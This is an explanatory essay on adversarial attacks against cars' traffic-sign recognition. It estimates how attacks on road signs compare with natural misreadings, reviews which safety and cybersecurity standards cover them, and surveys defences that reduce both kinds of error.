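Φ(t) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into t. The formula works because only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the noise moves the image across the boundary 1% of the time, the distance to the boundary is d = 2.33σ.

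The distance to the nearest error is much smaller than the total change made by the noise. Noise of size σ on n pixel values moves the image by about σ√n. The smaller images that Ford and colleagues used have 3,072 values, so with σ at 0.1, a typical noisy version is 5.54 away from the original, while the nearest error is only 0.23 away. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore use a change more than 20 times smaller than the noise. For a 60-by-60-pixel colour image of a sign, the change could be about 45 times smaller.

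| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ |
| 1% | 2.33σ |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ |

Reducing the error rate under noise from 1% to one in a million only doubles the size of the change an attacker has to make. A carmaker could therefore make its software much more reliable under noise and still leave it vulnerable to small, well-chosen changes.

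The geometry also explains why models do well on ordinary tests even though adversarial examples are so easy to find, a question Lu and colleagues raised in 2017. A flat boundary between right and wrong answers is enough, because in so many dimensions a region of wrong answers can be very close to an image and still contain few of that image's random variations. The explanation doesn't require the bubbles or tubes of wrong answers that Lu and colleagues imagined running through the space of images.

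Ford and colleagues found errors at roughly the predicted distances on two standard image collections, even though real boundaries are not perfectly flat. In one example, the formula predicted an error at 0.246 and a search found one at 0.189. For boundaries of any shape, a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that if μ is below 50%, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The guarantee does not cover the clean original.

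The formula can't convert a car's error rate on the road into a distance, because many road errors are unrelated to pixel noise. For example, a car can read an exit's speed limit correctly but wrongly apply it to the main road.

An attacker may also be unable to produce the nearest error, which can require a precise change to every pixel, including those showing the sky and the road. A sticker covers only part of the sign, and it must use printable colours and work from many distances and angles. The calculation also covers only a single image, whereas a car with sign memory gets several chances to read a sign.

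Noise is also a poor substitute for weather. Ford and colleagues trained some models on noisy images and others on worst-case changes. Both methods improved average performance across a range of image faults but made the models much worse in fog and low contrast. In the most severe contrast test, training on worst-case changes reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. A car using a model trained this way might resist some attacks better but miss more signs in fog.

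Still, the result implies that a successful laboratory attack need not reveal an unusual defect, since any model that makes some errors under noise probably also makes errors on inputs close to ordinary ones. The result does not show how often anyone will exploit those errors.

### One formula for both

For changes in the speed limit, a simple estimate adds the two kinds of harm:

total harm = N × e × h + N × a × s × k × h.

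- N is the number of limit changes that cars meet.
- e is the share they misread without any attack.
- h is the average harm of one such misreading.
- a is the share of changes at which someone has attempted an attack.
- s is the share of attempts that succeed.
- k is how many times more harm a successful attack does than a natural misreading.

Dividing the second term by the first gives the harm that attacks add, relative to the natural harm:

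a × s × k / e.

An estimate that ignores attackers sets a to zero. Assuming a worst-case attacker at every sign means setting a and s to 1 and k to its maximum.

Suppose cars misread 10% of changes without any attack, about the rate of the BMW i5 in Thatcham's test, and a successful attack does the same harm as a natural misreading. To raise the total harm by 1%, attacks must succeed at 0.1% of changes. If 6.67% of attempts succeed, as in Wang and colleagues' tests, attackers must make attempts at about 1.5% of changes (0.1/6.67). This rises to about 1.7% after allowing for attacks on signs that the car would have misread anyway, which add no harm.

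That would take a great many attackers. In Utah, 1.5% of signs showed vandalism of any kind, so attacks on speed limits would have to be as common as all other sign vandalism there. In Iowa, only 2% of incidents involved paint. If the same share of Utah's vandalised signs carried a real attack, a would be 0.03%, and attacks would add one misreading for every 5,000 natural ones. Even that estimate is probably far too high, since there seems to be no confirmed malicious case.

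Attacks matter less, relative to natural errors, in a less accurate car. At the MG ZS's error rate of about 26%, attackers would have to attempt an attack at 3.9% of changes to add 1%.

The success rate makes a larger difference. Using Wang and colleagues' rate of 6.67% assumes that a random sticker is paired with a random car and that the attack hides a sign. Ma and colleagues' fake signs succeeded in 97% of runs on two cars. At that rate, attempts at about 0.1% of changes would be enough.

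### When one attack does far more harm

The assumption that all misreadings do equal harm is the weakest part of the estimate. The next table changes only k, keeping the error rate at 10% and the success rate at 6.67%.

| Harm of one successful attack, compared with a natural misreading | Attempts needed to add 1% to the harm | Attempts needed to equal the natural harm |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 in 67 changes | Impossible, even with an attempt at every change |
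| 100 times | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 67 |
| 10,000 times | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 6,700 |

In a country with a million speed-limit signs on equally busy roads, one in 670,000 would be one or two altered signs at any time. About 150 altered signs would do as much harm as all the natural misreadings combined, and a few determined people could alter that many.

An example with invented numbers shows how k might get so large. Suppose half of natural misreadings give a speed limit that is too high, and one in 50 of those happens where somebody is at risk. If the others do no harm, an attacker who always picks the dangerous direction and place does 2 × 50 = 100 times the average harm. To reach 10,000 times, the attacker must also pick the one moment in 100 when somebody is in the way. A hacker who controls a roadside screen and can see the traffic might manage that, but someone who puts a sticker on a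 sign can't, because the sticker works on whichever car comes past.

But k describes the average successful attack, not the worst one. If one successful attack in 100 does 10,000 times the harm of a natural misreading and the other 99 do no more harm than a natural misreading, k is about 101. With driver assistance, the driver would probably correct the car or never follow the wrong limit in most successful attacks.

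A high k may also mean only that natural misreadings do very little harm. Ten thousand times that harm could still be small compared with the harm from speeding or drunk driving. Making that comparison requires a measurement of h, which nobody has made yet.

The formula gives the same risk for a thousand stickers that each fool one car as for a single hack that fools a thousand cars. The total harm may be the same, but the hack causes it all in one evening, before the carmaker can respond. A regulator could reasonably spend more to prevent the hack. Past vandalism is also little help in estimating how likely such a hack is, so the estimate is least reliable for attacks that could do the most damage at once.

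### How the standards divide the problem

Safety engineers and security engineers work to different standards. The safety standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when no part has broken. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives an object detector's wrong label as an example, and explains that the standard sorts events by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. Billboards showing a stop sign were presumably in the unsafe and unknown category until a Tesla braked for one.

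The standard doesn't specify how accurate a sign reader has to be. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that, for higher levels of automation, the standard suggests deriving each component's performance from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. But it is vague about how to do this.

ISO/SAE 21434 sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk to a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from first design to scrapping (ISO, 2021). It prescribes no particular technology, according to SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021). *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) adds that specific attacks are outside the standard's scope. A manufacturer can therefore follow the standard without testing its vehicles against any particular sticker attack.

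UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. According to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the vehicle maker must assess every threat on a list as well as "any other relevant risk". The list includes interference with sensors and false sensor readings, such as those caused by holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor, but it does not mention altered road signs. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection against cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a sign does not touch any of those components.

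An authority could still ask about stickers under "any other relevant risk". UNECE's *UN R155* (2022), a workshop summary, supports that broader reading because it concludes that the list should not become a checklist.

Judging by their published scopes, the rules probably divide the cases like this:

| Event | An unintended failure under ISO 21448? | A cyberattack under the other two? |
|---|---|---|
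| Ivy hides a stop sign | Yes | No |
| A thief takes a stop sign | Probably, because the car must cope with missing signs | No |
| A man wears a stop-sign T-shirt as a joke | Unclear | Unclear |
| Someone puts a calculated sticker on a sign | Probably not | Probably, as another relevant risk |
| A hacker shows a stop sign on a billboard | Probably not | Perhaps the car's response, but not the billboard's own security |

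*A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) notes that ISO/SAE 21434 does not cover the roadside units that communicate with cars. Advertising screens are even further removed from the vehicle, so the standard probably does not cover them either.

Dividing the work by motive is awkward because the camera may receive the same image whether the error is natural or caused by an attacker. A safety team could leave the T-shirt to the security team, which might leave it to the safety team because nobody has hacked anything. The framework for sensor attacks avoids this by applying the ISO 21448 process to attacks too. Engineers list hazardous situations, work out whether the vehicle stays safe when a sensor gives false information, whatever the reason, and change the design if it doesn't.

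New editions of the standards won't close the gap soon. ISO began work on a draft revision of ISO 21448 on 3 July 2026, and its listed scope still excludes cybersecurity threats. Krzeszewski (2025), in *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition*, expected work on the new security standard to start in 2026 and take at least three years.

### Which fixes serve both?

Nobody knows how often people will attempt attacks, so the safest investments are those that would be useful even if nobody ever did. For example, limiting how hard a car brakes on doubtful evidence reduces the harm of a false stop, whether the car saw a school-bus advert or a hacked screen. Rejecting speed limits that don't exist in the country also removes some natural misreadings and some fake signs, with almost no downside.

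Comparing the camera's detections with a map can expose both natural errors and attacks, such as the moon mistaken for a traffic light on a highway that has none, or a stop sign hidden by ivy or a sticker. Outdated or incomplete maps limit this check in both cases. UN Regulation 155 suggests comparing data from different sources as a defence against manipulated sensor data. Checking a sign's size, depth and surroundings also works against both pictures of signs in printed adverts and many deliberate fakes.

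Regular software updates correct known errors, and Raff and colleagues point out that retraining a model even every three months can also make an attacker's existing method much less effective. Faster repair of damaged signs would also remove ivy and stickers, provided the crew recognises the sticker as a problem.

Sign memory helps when a lorry or a sticker hides a sign, but it worsens the effects of false detections and fake signs. Waiting for several consistent readings partly offsets this.

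If attacks are rare, a defence that works only against them must have almost no side effects to be worth having. Suppose cars misread 10% of limit changes and attacks add 1% to the harm from those misreadings. A defence that stopped every attack but raised natural misreadings from 10% to 10.1% would cancel its own benefit. If attacks added 50% to the harm, the same defence would be worth having as long as natural misreadings stayed below 15%.
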